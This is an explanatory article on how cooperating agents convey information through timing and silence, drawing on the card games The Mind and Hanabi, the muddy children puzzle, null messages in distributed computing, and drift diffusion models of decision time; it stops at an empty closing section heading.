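# Signalling by timing alone: how cooperating agents convey and infer intent when they may not communicate

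## What it means to signal by timing alone

Signalling by timing alone means informing a partner by when one acts, without sending a message. Game theorists, information theorists, computer scientists and psychologists have all studied it. In the card game *The Mind*, for example, two players must lay their cards in ascending order without speaking, gesturing or seeing each other's cards. When one holds the 20 and the other holds the 55, the 20 must be played first for the round to succeed. Until then, each player can judge when to play only from their own card and how long the other has waited.

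### Two card games

Wolfgang Warsch's card game *The Mind* appeared in 2018. Its deck has cards numbered 1 to 100. Each of the two to four players receives one card in level 1, two in level 2 and so on, and a pair has to clear twelve levels to win. There are no turns. Whoever believes they hold the lowest card still in play lays it down, and players must play their own lowest card first. If someone plays too high a card, the team loses a life (a pair starts with two), sets aside every lower card and carries on. If everyone agrees, the team can use up a "throwing star" to make each player discard their lowest card face up.

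The rulebook of *The Mind* forbids players to disclose their cards, consult each other or use secret signals. In a box that newcomers should preferably not read before their first session, the publisher explains that players rely on their sense of time, so they play a 5 quickly and hold an 80 for a while. The publisher adds that players should not count seconds and that the pace is normally faster than one second per number.

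Around a table, players' faces and hand movements can also reveal information. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, removed these cues by moving a two-player, ten-level version of the game onto a screen. Each player knows their own cards, the cards already on the pile, the number of cards their partner still holds and the time since the last play. After a mistake, the program automatically plays the lower cards.

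Before anyone moves, the holder of the 20 can work out the chance that the partner should go first. Of the 99 cards the partner might hold, 19 are lower, so the chance is about 19 percent. For the holder of the 55, it is 54 in 99, or about 55 percent. The holder of the 20 therefore has good reason to move early, and the holder of the 55 has good reason to wait. The odds alone do not determine how long to wait, and researchers have proposed several rules for that.

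Hanabi, another cooperative card game, restricts communication without banning it. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules. Two to five players try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players see every hand except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. Every hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team recovers a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. Three failed plays end the game. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Players therefore have to infer more from each other's behaviour than the hints literally contain.

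Time has no official role in *Hanabi*. The length of a pause before a hint doesn't change the cards, so it can only convey information. In *The Mind*, waiting conveys information and also determines the order in which the cards are played.

### Cues and signals

Private information is what one agent knows and its partner does not. In *The Mind*, the relevant private information is the value of a player's lowest card. In *Hanabi*, a player's private information is about the partner's hand, which the partner cannot see.

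Biologists distinguish between cues and signals, two ways that behaviour can reveal private information. Smaldino (2024), in *Signaling*, gives the example of an injured deer whose limp shows a wolf that it will be easy prey. The limp is a cue, because the deer does not limp in order to inform anyone and gains nothing by it. A tiger that scratches marks high on a tree trunk, by contrast, produces a signal, since the marks show other tigers how big the owner of the territory is.

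The standard biological definition, by Maynard Smith and Harper, requires that a signal evolved because of its effect on others and that the receiver's response also evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024) points out that, read strictly, this would exclude the words of human languages. To include them, Smaldino counts learning alongside genetic evolution, because learning also selects for what works. On this wider definition, a signal is a feature of behaviour that an agent produces, or keeps through learning, because it informs an observer.

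Cues can turn into signals. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) describes the usual hypothesis about dogs that bare their teeth. Bared teeth at first only preceded a bite, other animals came to anticipate the attack, and selection on both sides then turned the movement into a threat display. A similar change can happen during an evening of *The Mind*. In the first round, the player holding the 55 waits only to avoid a mistake, so the wait is a cue. A few rounds later, the partner has begun to read the length of such waits. If the player now keeps them steady because the partner reads them, they have become signals, even if they last exactly as long as before.

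### Four kinds of delay

A four-second pause looks the same whatever caused it. If a player pauses to reach for a glass of water, and would have done so with any card in hand, the pause carries no information about the card, though a partner may still infer something from it. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of systems in which several language models work together, lists misjudgment and over-interpretation among the risks of inferring a partner's intentions from behaviour.

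A delay can also reveal information unintentionally. Suppose a Hanabi player hesitates for twenty seconds between a safe discard and a risky play. The partner concludes that the choice was difficult, and perhaps something about why. Thinking time is mostly a cue rather than a signal. Cartmill likens the contrast between signal and cue to the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the expression a person gives and the expression a person gives off.

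Other delays are meant to inform. Two drivers reach a junction together, and one waits longer than caution requires to show the other that it is safe to go. They agreed on nothing beforehand, so the second driver has to work out why the first is waiting.

Partners can also agree in advance on what a delay means. Two Hanabi players might decide before the game that a five-second pause means "your oldest card is safe to discard". A rule that assigns a message to each delay is a timing code. In *Wait a Second*, Eger and Gruss (2019) built Hanabi agents that use delays in place of the game's hints.

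Convention lies between the driver's improvised pause and a timing code. The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem within a group. Partners follow it because each expects the other to, although another regularity would have served as well. Driving on the right is an example. Lewis's analysis is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). A convention needs no explicit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates this with David Hume's two men in a rowing boat, who match their strokes without promising each other anything. Players of *The Mind* who drift towards half a second per card number do much the same. A full second would have worked equally well if both players had used it.

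### Implicit and explicit communication

Researchers who build groups of robots or software agents usually divide communication into explicit and implicit. They disagree about where to draw the line, and this disagreement matters for timing.

In an influential definition by the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues, communication is explicit when the sender intends to share specific information, and implicit when the information is inherent in behaviour and nobody conveys it deliberately. In *The Need for Combining Implicit and Explicit Communication in Cooperative Robotic Systems* (2018), Gildert, Millard and colleagues also require explicit communication to be intentional, and add that it travels over an established channel. They define implicit communication as communication in which the observer infers the information independently.

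Intention is an awkward concept to apply to machines. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, object that it requires researchers to ascribe human-like mental states to artificial agents. They instead study "implicit signals", a notion from De Greeff and Nolfi that covers whatever an agent's physical position reveals to its teammates. In their chase game, each pursuer sees where the others are and receives no messages, so they can study signalling without deciding what any pursuer meant. *Modelling Implicit Communication in Multi-Agent Systems with Hybrid Input/Output Automata* (2012) uses a broader definition, counting any exchange of information through observation as implicit communication.

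Defining explicit communication by intention also causes problems with people. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) notes that people adjust their facial expressions when they know someone is watching, which would make these expressions, a standard example of implicit communication, explicit. It instead bases the distinction on how the receiver interprets the communication. Explicit communication can be interpreted directly, while implicit communication requires subjective inference. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases the distinction on the channel, and reserves "explicit" for a direct channel that is independent of the environment in which the agents act.

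Applied to the delays above, these definitions give different verdicts.

| What the definition turns on | Hesitation that leaks | Pause meant to inform | Pause with an agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention (Breazeal and colleagues) | Implicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Intention and an established channel (Gildert and colleagues) | Implicit | Unclear | Explicit, if the agreement establishes a channel |
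| Directness of interpretation (Campos and Adorno) | Implicit | Implicit | Explicit |
| A channel separate from the environment (Wang and colleagues) | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit |

Bard and colleagues treat Hanabi's hints as the game's explicit communication, whereas Wang and colleagues count Hanabi among the games that have no direct communication. We can therefore infer little from the word "implicit" about whether a delay was deliberate. The distinction between cue and signal is more useful here because it concerns why the behaviour occurs. If a trained agent pauses only because pausing brought reward when its partner responded to it, the pause is a signal, whether or not the agent has intentions.

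### Timing among the other channels

Behaviour can convey information without a message through the choice of action as well as through timing. If a Hanabi player points out a single red card when other hints were available, the partner can infer that the card is playable, since there would otherwise have been little reason to mention it. Experienced players extend this with a move called the finesse. Player A gives player C a hint about a 2 that C will wrongly take to be playable. Player B, who sees C's hand, asks why A would give such a bad hint and concludes that B must be holding the missing 1 of that colour. B plays the 1, which makes C's 2 playable, so a single hint token gets two cards played without relying on timing.

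Movement and force also convey information. A robot that changes direction reveals something about where it is going, and when two robots carry a box, the follower can infer the leader's course from the force on the box. Speed combines timing and movement, because an observer watching a slow reach learns from its path as well as its duration.

A practical way to isolate timing is to fix what the agent does and ask whether the timing can still vary. *The Mind* comes close to passing this test by design, because players must always play their lowest card and can choose only when to play it.

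### Bayes' rule and the vocabulary of waiting

A delay informs a partner when its probability depends on the private information. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a partner answers quickly in 8 of 10 easy cases and in 2 of 10 hard ones, and that easy and hard cases are equally common. Over 20 cases, 10 of each kind, the partner gives 10 quick answers, and 8 of them come from easy cases. After a quick answer, the probability that the case was easy is therefore 8 in 10. In symbols:

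P(easy | quick) = P(quick | easy) × P(easy) / P(quick) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8

The probability before the evidence, here 0.5, is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The posterior depends on the prior as well as the evidence. If hard cases are three times as common as easy ones, then 10 easy cases yield 8 quick answers and 30 hard cases yield 6, so the probability that a quick answer comes from an easy case is only 8 in 14, or about 57 percent. If the partner were equally quick in both kinds of case, the posterior would equal the prior, as with the player who reached for the water.

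"Quick" and "slow" are crude categories for a game in which time is continuous, so two further notions replace them. One is the survival probability, which is the probability that an agent has still not acted by a given time, given what it knows. If a partner holds the 20 in 100 rounds and is still waiting after eight seconds in 40 of them, the survival probability at eight seconds is 40 percent.

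The hazard rate is the rate at which an agent acts at a given moment, given that it has not yet acted. If the partner plays during the next second in 10 of those 40 remaining rounds, the hazard rate is about 25 percent per second. The 60 rounds in which the card is already down are not counted. If the hazard rate is constant, the partner is as likely to act in the next second after a long wait as after a short one. Yang and colleagues let the rate rise with time in their model of a player to capture impatience.

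When the evidence is that a partner has not acted yet, survival probabilities replace, in Bayes' rule, the "quick in 8 of 10" used above.

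## How silence becomes evidence

Ana and Ben have been playing *The Mind* for an hour and have settled into a tempo of half a second per card number. Ten seconds into a new round, neither has played a card. Ana infers from Ben's wait that he probably holds nothing below 20.

### The argument and its premises

If Ben held a card below 20, he would have played it within ten seconds. Ana knows this about Ben, and by her own sense of time, ten seconds have passed. Since he has not played, she infers that he probably has no such card.

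People reason about the news in the same way. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists the five conditions that Goldberg thinks make it reliable: the person relies on some source, the source covers the subject reliably, enough time has passed for a report to come out, no report has reached the person, and they would have noticed one if it had.

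Goldberg describes a failure of this reasoning in a column for the Illinois Times. A friend refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but news outlets had given it little coverage, so his not having heard was hardly evidence. By contrast, someone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume that it is still standing.

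Each of Ana's premises can be false while the others are true. If Ben has gone to answer the door, he would not have played a low card by now even if he had one, so Ana learns nothing from the wait. She also learns nothing if he has not looked at his cards, or if he has something to gain by waiting.

If a stranger took Ana's seat and Ben played as steadily as ever, she would observe the same ten seconds but could not convert them into a card number. If she wrongly assumed a full second per number, she would rule out only the cards below 10.

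Ana can also misjudge the time. If only six seconds have passed when she thinks it has been ten, she rules out the cards from 13 to 19 too early. Ben is still waiting to play his 15 when she lays down her 20, and the team loses a life.

### Muddy children

In the muddy children puzzle, all the premises hold perfectly, so we can count exactly how much each silence contributes. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the puzzle to introduce reasoning about what others know. Some children get mud on their foreheads while playing. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same moment.

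In another version, which van Ditmarsch (2026) treats as typical in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, the children step forward instead of answering. A child who cannot tell whether they are muddy stays put, so a round in which nobody moves is silent. Our example has three children, Anne, Bill and Cath.

If only Anne is muddy, she sees two clean faces. She knows someone is muddy, so she concludes that it is her and steps forward in round 1.

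If Anne and Bill are both muddy, Anne sees mud on Bill but cannot tell whether she is muddy too. She reasons that if she were clean, Bill would see no mud and would step forward in round 1. When he doesn't, she concludes that she is muddy. Bill reasons about Anne in the same way, and both step forward in round 2.

If all three are muddy, Anne again supposes that she is clean. Bill and Cath would then be the only muddy children, and both would step forward in round 2, as in the previous case. When they don't, Anne knows that she is muddy. Bill and Cath reason the same way about themselves, so all three step forward in round 3.

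If k children are muddy, those k step forward in round k, having learned from the k−1 silent rounds that they are muddy. Listing the possibilities for three children also shows this. There are eight combinations of clean and muddy children, and the father's announcement rules out the one in which all are clean, leaving seven. The first silent round rules out the three combinations with one muddy child, and the second rules out the three with two, leaving only the combination in which all three are muddy.

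Halpern and Moses prove that without the father's announcement nobody would ever work out the answer, even when two or more children are muddy and every child can already see mud. Suppose again that Anne and Bill are muddy. Anne sees the mud on Bill, but for all she knows she is clean and Bill sees none. Without the announcement, Bill would have no reason to step forward in round 1 even if he saw no mud. He would stay put whether Anne was clean or muddy, so she could learn nothing from his staying put. Once the father has spoken, Bill would step forward if he saw no mud, so Anne can infer from his not doing so that she is muddy.

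The father's statement also has to be public. If he told each child privately, Anne would not know that Bill had heard. Halpern and Moses show that k muddy children need k layers of "everyone knows that" there is mud, and that before the father speaks they have only k−1. His statement gives them every layer at once, a state called common knowledge.

### When the rounds come apart

The rounds are easy to overlook, and early versions of the puzzle lacked them. Van Ditmarsch reprints one from 1942 in which three philosophers wake from a nap with painted faces and laugh at each other. One stops laughing when he realises from the others' behaviour that his own face must be painted too. But as van Ditmarsch points out, the other two are equally good at logic, so it is unclear why they don't stop as well, or in what order they would. Without rounds, nobody can say how long a philosopher should keep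 laughing before the others can infer anything from it.

*Cheating Husbands and Other Stories* (Moses, Dolev and Halpern, 1986) examines what happens as timing becomes less reliable. Its stories take place in a town ruled by a line of queens, where each wife knows whether every other husband is unfaithful, but not whether her own is. A wife who works out that her husband is unfaithful must shoot him. Under one queen, Henrietta II, the wives learn from individual letters, instead of a public announcement, that at least one husband is unfaithful. Everyone knows that the letters will arrive eventually, but nobody knows on which day.

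Van Ditmarsch retells this with the three children. The father hands each child a private envelope at some unknown time, saying that at least one child is muddy. If Anne and Bill are muddy and all the envelopes arrive before the first request, nobody steps forward in round 1. Anne can't conclude that she is muddy, since Bill may have stayed put only because his envelope had not come yet. Bill has the same doubt about her, so both stay put in round 2, and nobody ever steps forward, however often the father asks. The silence is useless even though every child has the information, because no child can say by when another would have acted.

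A deadline would fix this. Suppose it is common knowledge that every envelope arrives before the third request. If Anne were clean, Bill would step forward at the third request at the latest. He doesn't, so she steps forward at the fourth. Bill does the same, so the late start delays them both by two rounds.

Van Ditmarsch also considers what happens when someone makes a mistake. If only Anne is muddy but she wrongly stays put in round 1, Bill sees one muddy face, takes her silence to mean that she sees mud too, and concludes that he is muddy. Cath reasons the same way, and in round 2 both step forward in error, although their reasoning is logical.

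In another variation, Anne and Bill are muddy, and the father empties a bucket of water over Anne in front of everyone. She now knows that she is clean and steps forward in round 1 whatever she sees on the others. Bill therefore learns nothing about his own face from what she does and cannot work out whether he is muddy.

*Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle* (Trufaș, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the puzzle without shared rounds, in which each child proceeds at their own pace. The children therefore have to send explicit messages, each identifying the sender, the round they have reached and whether they have worked out their own state. In the original puzzle, the children could work out the round number by counting the father's requests.

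### Null messages

Computers in a network can't easily tell what a missing message means, because messages take time to arrive and clocks disagree. In *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Lamport (1984) worked out what computers need in order to communicate by silence. Programmers already used timeouts, in which a program assumes that something has broken if a reply takes too long. Lamport showed that a program could infer other things from the lack of a message.

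In Lamport's procedure, the sender may send a message at an agreed time T or send nothing. The receiver waits until its own clock shows T + δ + ε, where δ is the longest time it can take to produce and deliver a message and ε is the largest possible difference between the two clocks. If nothing has arrived by then, the receiver records a null message, which is the information the sender conveys by not sending a message when it could have.

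Suppose the agreed time is noon, delivery takes at most two seconds and the clocks differ by at most one second. The receiver must wait until its clock shows three seconds past noon. If its clock is one second ahead of the sender's, it shows one second past noon when the sender's shows noon, and a message that takes the full two seconds arrives at three seconds past. A receiver that stopped waiting at two seconds past could mistake a message still on its way for a null message.

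In practice there may be no absolute limit on delivery time. Lamport advises choosing δ large enough to cover almost all messages and treating any that arrive later as failures. A larger δ makes mistakes rarer but lengthens the wait.

With clocks that count nanoseconds, a sender can in principle send a billion messages a second in this way, almost all of them null. In a later comment on *Using Time Instead of Timeout for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Lamport admitted to having used the idea as "something of a gimmick" to justify the paper. Designers have since found a practical use for it, which is to move communication from common situations to rare ones. Some actual messages are still needed, because a receiver can learn from silence only if a message would have come under other circumstances. If every machine in a network reports only trouble, the network carries no actual messages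 while all is well.

A crashed machine is also silent. Lamport observed that a null message can mean "I have failed". If a sender that may have crashed is supposed to stay silent only when some condition holds, the receiver can infer from its silence only that the condition holds or that the sender has failed.

For some tasks, an agent can act on silence without knowing its cause. Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, discuss atomic commitment, in which several databases must either all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. The rules allow them to abandon it if any machine votes against it or fails. A machine that expects a vote in favour and receives nothing can therefore support abandoning the transaction without finding out whether the silent machine voted against it or failed. Carrying out the transaction, however, requires knowing that every machine voted in favour.

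### Silent choirs

Goren and Moses found a way to resolve the ambiguity when the number of possible crashes has a known limit. It relies on several machines staying silent together, which Goren and Moses call a silent choir. One example has three computers (a source, a helper and a receiver), at most one of which may crash. The source holds either 1 or 0, and the receiver needs to find out whether it holds 1.

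1. In round 1, the source sends the helper a message if the value is 1, and sends nothing if it is 0.
2. In round 2, the source sends the receiver an alarm if the value is 0. The helper sends the receiver an alarm if it got no message in round 1.
3. If the receiver gets no alarm by the end of round 2, it concludes that the value is 1.

To check the conclusion, suppose the value had been 0. The source would have sent an alarm unless it had crashed. The helper, having received nothing, would also have sent an alarm unless it had crashed. Both could be silent only if both had crashed, but at most one can crash, so the value is 1.

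The scheme can leave the receiver uninformed, but the receiver never wrongly concludes that the value is 1. If the value is 1 but the source crashes before contacting the helper, the helper sends an alarm and the receiver never learns the value. With a single receiver, the scheme uses no fewer messages than sending the value directly. With a hundred receivers, the silence of the source and the helper can inform all of them at once, and the only message sent is still the one from the source to the helper.

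If up to f computers may crash, the choir needs at least f+1 members so that at least one is certain to be working. Goren and Moses prove that this minimum is necessary. When nothing has crashed and no message from the source reaches the receiver, directly or through others, the receiver can learn that the value is 1 only if at least f+1 computers, including the source, already knew it before the final silent round. With f or fewer, the receiver would have observed the same thing if the value had been 0 and all of those computers had crashed before telling anyone.

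They used the idea to speed up atomic commitment. Suppose ten computers are voting on a transaction and at most one may crash. In round 1, nine of them send their votes in favour to the tenth, which acts as coordinator. If the coordinator receives all nine and is also in favour, it sends a message to one other computer in round 2, and these two form the choir. In round 3, either of them raises an alarm if anything was missing, and a computer that receives no alarm carries out the transaction. When all goes well, this takes ten messages and three rounds. The best earlier method that used so few messages would have taken twelve rounds.

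The failures so far have been crashes, but a faulty machine may also behave arbitrarily or even maliciously, and then no observer can rely on its silence. Goren and Moses (2019), in *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case*, consider machines that must agree on 1 or 0 even if some of them, fewer than a third, are faulty in this way. Every machine that starts with 0 sends an error message to all the others, and every machine that starts with 1 stays silent. If a machine hears nothing, it can infer that every *correct* machine started with 1, and it decides on 1. It learns nothing about the faulty machines, but it doesn't need to. When all the machines are working and start with 1, they agree after one round without sending any messages.

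Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022), in *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*, asked exactly which patterns of silence suffice. A silent choir is necessary but not sufficient. Even when f+1 computers have the news and stay silent, the receiver may be unable to conclude anything, because they might have stayed silent without the news. A null message conveys information only if the sender would have sent a real one in some other circumstances, and what it conveys depends on those circumstances.

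They also show that some members of the choir need no connection to the receiver. In their example, a source can reach three intermediaries at a cost of 1 per message, and each intermediary can reach the receiver at a cost of 1,000. Up to two computers may crash. When the value is 1, the source sends messages to two intermediaries and deliberately sends nothing to the third. All three then send nothing to the receiver. When the value is 0, the source sends that value to all three, and they pass it on to the receiver.

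If the value were 0, the receiver could hear nothing only after three crashes, and at most two are possible. The two intermediaries that were waiting for a real message would both have to crash, and the third would be silent only if it or the source had also crashed. The receiver therefore learns from silence that the value is 1, at a total cost of 2, whereas sending a real message through one intermediary would have cost 1,001. When the value is 0, the cost can reach 3,003, so the method is worth using only if that case is rare.

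Nataf and colleagues use the term "f-resilient message block" for the general pattern, which may mix real and null messages. They prove that the receiver can learn the value in a run without failures if and only if the messages form such a block.

### Weighing silence against absence

Two partners on their own have no choir. If Ben is silent, there is nobody else whose silence Ana could set beside his, and she has to work with probabilities. Bayes' rule takes a convenient form for this purpose. Odds are the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses, and each stretch of silence multiplies them by the ratio of the survival probabilities:

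odds of A against B after silence until time t = prior odds × S_A(t) / S_B(t)

S_A(t) and S_B(t) are the partner's survival probabilities at time t under A and B. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* applies the same ratio to a bus that may not be running. A minute without a bus is almost no evidence that the service is not running, but half an hour is strong evidence, because a normal service would very likely have produced a bus by then.

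Suppose that Ben can see a lamp that is red or green with equal probability. Ana cannot see the lamp or Ben, but she can see a gate that opens when he presses a button. If the lamp is red, he presses the button as soon as he finds the button in the dark. If it is green, he never presses it. In 20 of every 100 red cases, he is still searching after ten seconds. The probability that the gate is still closed at ten seconds, called the survival probability, is therefore 0.2 for red and 1 for green. If Ana sees that the gate is still closed then, the odds of red against green fall from 1:1 to 0.2:1, and the probability of red falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

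Now suppose that Ben is away from his post in one round out of ten, whatever the colour of the lamp. If he is away, the gate stays shut. The survival probability for red at ten seconds is now

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

while for green it is still 1. The odds of red become 0.28:1, which is a probability of about 22 percent. At ten seconds the possible absence makes only a modest difference. It matters far more if Ana keeps waiting. The table assumes that Ben's hazard rate in red cases is constant, so that each further ten seconds leaves a fifth of the remaining searches unfinished.

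| Seconds of silence | Probability of red, Ben certainly there | Probability of red, Ben away in 1 round of 10 | Probability that Ben is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% | 18% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 10% | 18% |

If Ben is certainly there, Ana can become as confident as she likes that the lamp is green by waiting longer. His hazard rate for pressing the button is about 0.16 per second when the lamp is red and zero when it is green, so each second of silence cuts the odds of red by about 15 percent. If he may be away, then as the silence continues, he is absent from a growing share of the red rounds that are still silent. The hazard rate that Ana should expect in red cases therefore sinks towards zero, and she stops learning. The probability of red never falls below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

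Evidence that Ben is at his post can lower that limit, but waiting longer cannot. If he has to press the button once at the start of each round to show he is there, and then wanders off in only one round out of a hundred, the limit falls to about 1 percent.

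## What a pause reveals about a partner's thinking

In the lamp example, Ben knew what to do as soon as he saw the colour, and only the search for the button delayed him. Usually people also need time to decide, like the Hanabi player who hesitates over a risky play. To learn from such a hesitation, a partner needs some idea of how the difficulty of a decision affects the time it takes.

### Why close decisions take longer

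Psychologists often describe choices between two options with the drift diffusion model. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about which option is better and decides once the evidence for one outweighs the evidence for the other by a set amount. The balance of evidence starts at zero and moves at a steady average rate, called the drift, while random fluctuations push it up and down. The person chooses option A if the balance reaches an upper boundary at +a, or option B if it reaches a lower boundary at −a.

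The drift v is large and positive if the person strongly prefers A, close to zero if they like both options about equally, and negative if they prefer B. The distance a represents caution, because someone whose boundaries are farther away needs more evidence before deciding.

If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per unit of time and the person prefers A, then:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

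mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in its brackets grows.

Suppose a = 1. With a weak preference, v = 0.2, the person chooses the option they prefer 60 percent of the time and takes 0.99 time units on average. With a strong preference, v = 2, they choose it 98 percent of the time and take 0.48 units on average. People therefore spend longest on the choices where they care least which option they take.

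Decision times have the same distribution for v = −0.2 as for v = 0.2, so someone who sees only how long a decision took can infer how close it was, but not which way it leaned.

We can also work out how much a single decision time reveals. Suppose Ana knows that half of Ben's decisions are close (v = 0.2) and half are clear (v = 2), and that a = 1. In this model, the odds that a decision taking time t was close rather than clear are 0.27 × exp(1.98t), which gives the following posteriors.

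| Decision time | Probability that the decision was close | Probability that Ben chose what he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% |
| 1 | 66% | 73% |
| 2 | 93% | 62% |

Ana learns much more here from a long pause than from a quick answer. If Ben takes long enough, she can be almost certain that the decision was close, because a strong drift would have carried the evidence to a boundary by then. But however quickly he answers, the probability of a close decision never falls below 21 percent, because random fluctuations sometimes settle a close decision almost at once.

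But Ana has to know how cautious Ben is. If he is more cautious, with a = 2, a clear decision takes him 1.00 units on average, almost exactly as long as a close decision takes someone with a = 1. He will almost never choose the wrong option in the clear decision, while the less cautious person does so 40 percent of the time in the close one.

### Inferring preferences from choices and times

People may reason about each other as if they knew this model. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) begins with a friend who has to choose between a film and a hike and immediately picks the film. Offered a film or a museum, she hesitates before picking the film again. She has never had to choose between the hike and the museum, but we would guess that she prefers the museum, because her hesitation suggests that the second choice was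 closer.

Gates and colleagues obtain this inference by running the drift diffusion model backwards. The observer starts with a prior over how much the other person values each option, and assumes that the drift is proportional to the difference between the two values. For any pair of values, the model then gives the probability of the observed choice at the observed time. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior:

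P(values | choice, time) ∝ P(values) × P(choice, time | values)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The choice mainly reveals which option the person values more, and the time reveals by how much.

In their first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between items in two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They then rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, on a scale that effectively ran from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). Each extra second lowered the rating by about 2.9 points, but 40 participants gave the maximum rating after every video, however long the pause.

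The second experiment tested the inference about the hike and the museum. The 478 participants saw someone choose A over B in 3 seconds and A over C in 9 seconds, then predicted that person's choice between B and C. The choices alone don't show which of the two the person prefers, but the times suggest that C is closer to A in value. On a slider with 50 points on either side of even odds, participants leaned towards C by 8 points. When the person had instead chosen both B and C over A, B quickly and C slowly, participants leaned towards B by about 15 points. The model had predicted equally strong leanings in these two cases. When the choices alone settled the order, participants leaned by 22 to 25 points. These results suggest that participants used the times but trusted them less than the choices.

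Gates and colleagues also tested whether observers consider how careful the chooser is. According to the model, a quick choice by a careful person strongly suggests a strong preference, because careful people need more evidence before they choose, and that much evidence rarely accumulates quickly unless the preference is strong. A careless person might choose just as quickly between two things they like equally. The difference between a quick choice and a slow one should therefore affect observers' inferences more when the chooser is careful.

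Three experiments, each with about 480 participants, described the person choosing as either careful or careless. One used the videos again, one used text messages and one used short written stories. In all three, participants inferred a stronger preference from quick choices than from slow ones, and from careful people than from careless ones. But there was little sign that they gave more weight to how long the choice took when the person was careful. This effect was small with the text messages, fell short of statistical significance with the videos and was absent with the stories.

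The videos and text messages were poor tests because many participants didn't accept that the "careless" person was careless. In the videos, for instance, that person looked focused. Most participants did accept the descriptions in the stories, so the lack of an effect there is harder to dismiss, although the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. People seem to know that caution matters, but may not adjust for it as they should according to the model.

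Very quick choices might also be an exception to the rule that a quicker choice means a stronger preference. Someone who leans towards one option before looking at the evidence may choose it almost immediately without liking it much more than the other. Gates and colleagues saw no sign of this, but the quickest choices in their study took three seconds.

*A Common Mechanism Underlying Food Choice and Social Decisions* found that an evidence-accumulation model fitted to choices between foods also predicted how people divided money and how long they took to decide. The people in these experiments decided alone and anonymously, so the result doesn't show that the model would hold for players who know that a partner is watching how long they take.

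### Hesitating before following the crowd

People can also use each other's hesitation to make better decisions. Frydman and Krajbich (2022), in *Using Response Times to Infer Others’ Private Information*, tested this with 72 students in groups of eight. In each round, the students took turns predicting which of two equally likely states, A or B, was the true one, and each earned a dollar for a correct prediction. Before predicting, each student received a private clue that was right two times out of three and saw the predictions of everyone before them. In 15 rounds they could also see how long each earlier student had taken, and in another 15 they could not. Every turn lasted ten seconds however quickly the student answered, so nobody could work out the hidden times.

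In this game, predictions can quickly stop revealing what people know. Each clue for A doubles the odds of A, and each clue for B halves them. Suppose the first two students have clues for A and predict A. If the third has a clue for B, the odds are still 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favour of A, so the third should still predict A. Because the third would predict A with either clue, the fourth student learns nothing from this prediction. From then on everyone should predict A, even if A is wrong. Economists call this an information cascade.

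If the third student hesitates, the fourth can learn more. Suppose the fourth also has a clue for B. Without knowing the third student's clue, the fourth would put the odds of A at 2 to 1. Those odds would fall to 1 to 1 if the hesitation made it certain that the third had a clue for B, or rise to 4 to 1 if a quick answer made it certain that the third had a clue for A.

The students' times did reveal this kind of information. Students took 1.9 seconds on average to follow the majority when their own clue agreed with it, and 3.9 seconds when their clue disagreed. Different sequences of earlier predictions don't fully explain this gap, because it also appeared when Frydman and Krajbich compared only rounds in which everyone so far had made the same prediction, though not after a run of seven.

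Later students used these times. Frydman and Krajbich looked at students from the fourth position onwards whose clue contradicted the prediction just before theirs. These students followed their own clue 65.5 percent of the time if they could see that the previous student had been slow, compared with 33.1 percent if they could see that the previous student had been fast. When the times were hidden, the figures were 42.7 percent after a slow student and 38.0 percent after a fast one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

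In this experiment, slower predictions were more often wrong, so the students were right to give them less weight. A slow prediction might have deserved more weight if the student had used the time to think harder.

Seeing the times helped only when the first two clues were both wrong, which happens in one round in nine. In those rounds, later students whose own clue contradicted the previous prediction earned $0.30 per round with the times and $0.11 without them. Across all rounds, students in the same position earned $0.58 with the times and $0.56 without them, which is not a significant difference. Frydman and Krajbich's simulations suggest that average earnings would have risen only from $0.64 to $0.68 even if the times had revealed every clue perfectly.

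The hesitations seem to have been cues rather than signals. The students took about as long when others could see their times as when they couldn't, and their own earnings didn't depend on what anyone did afterwards. But people bargaining over a price may have good reason to hide a hesitation.

### Inferring preferences from speed alone

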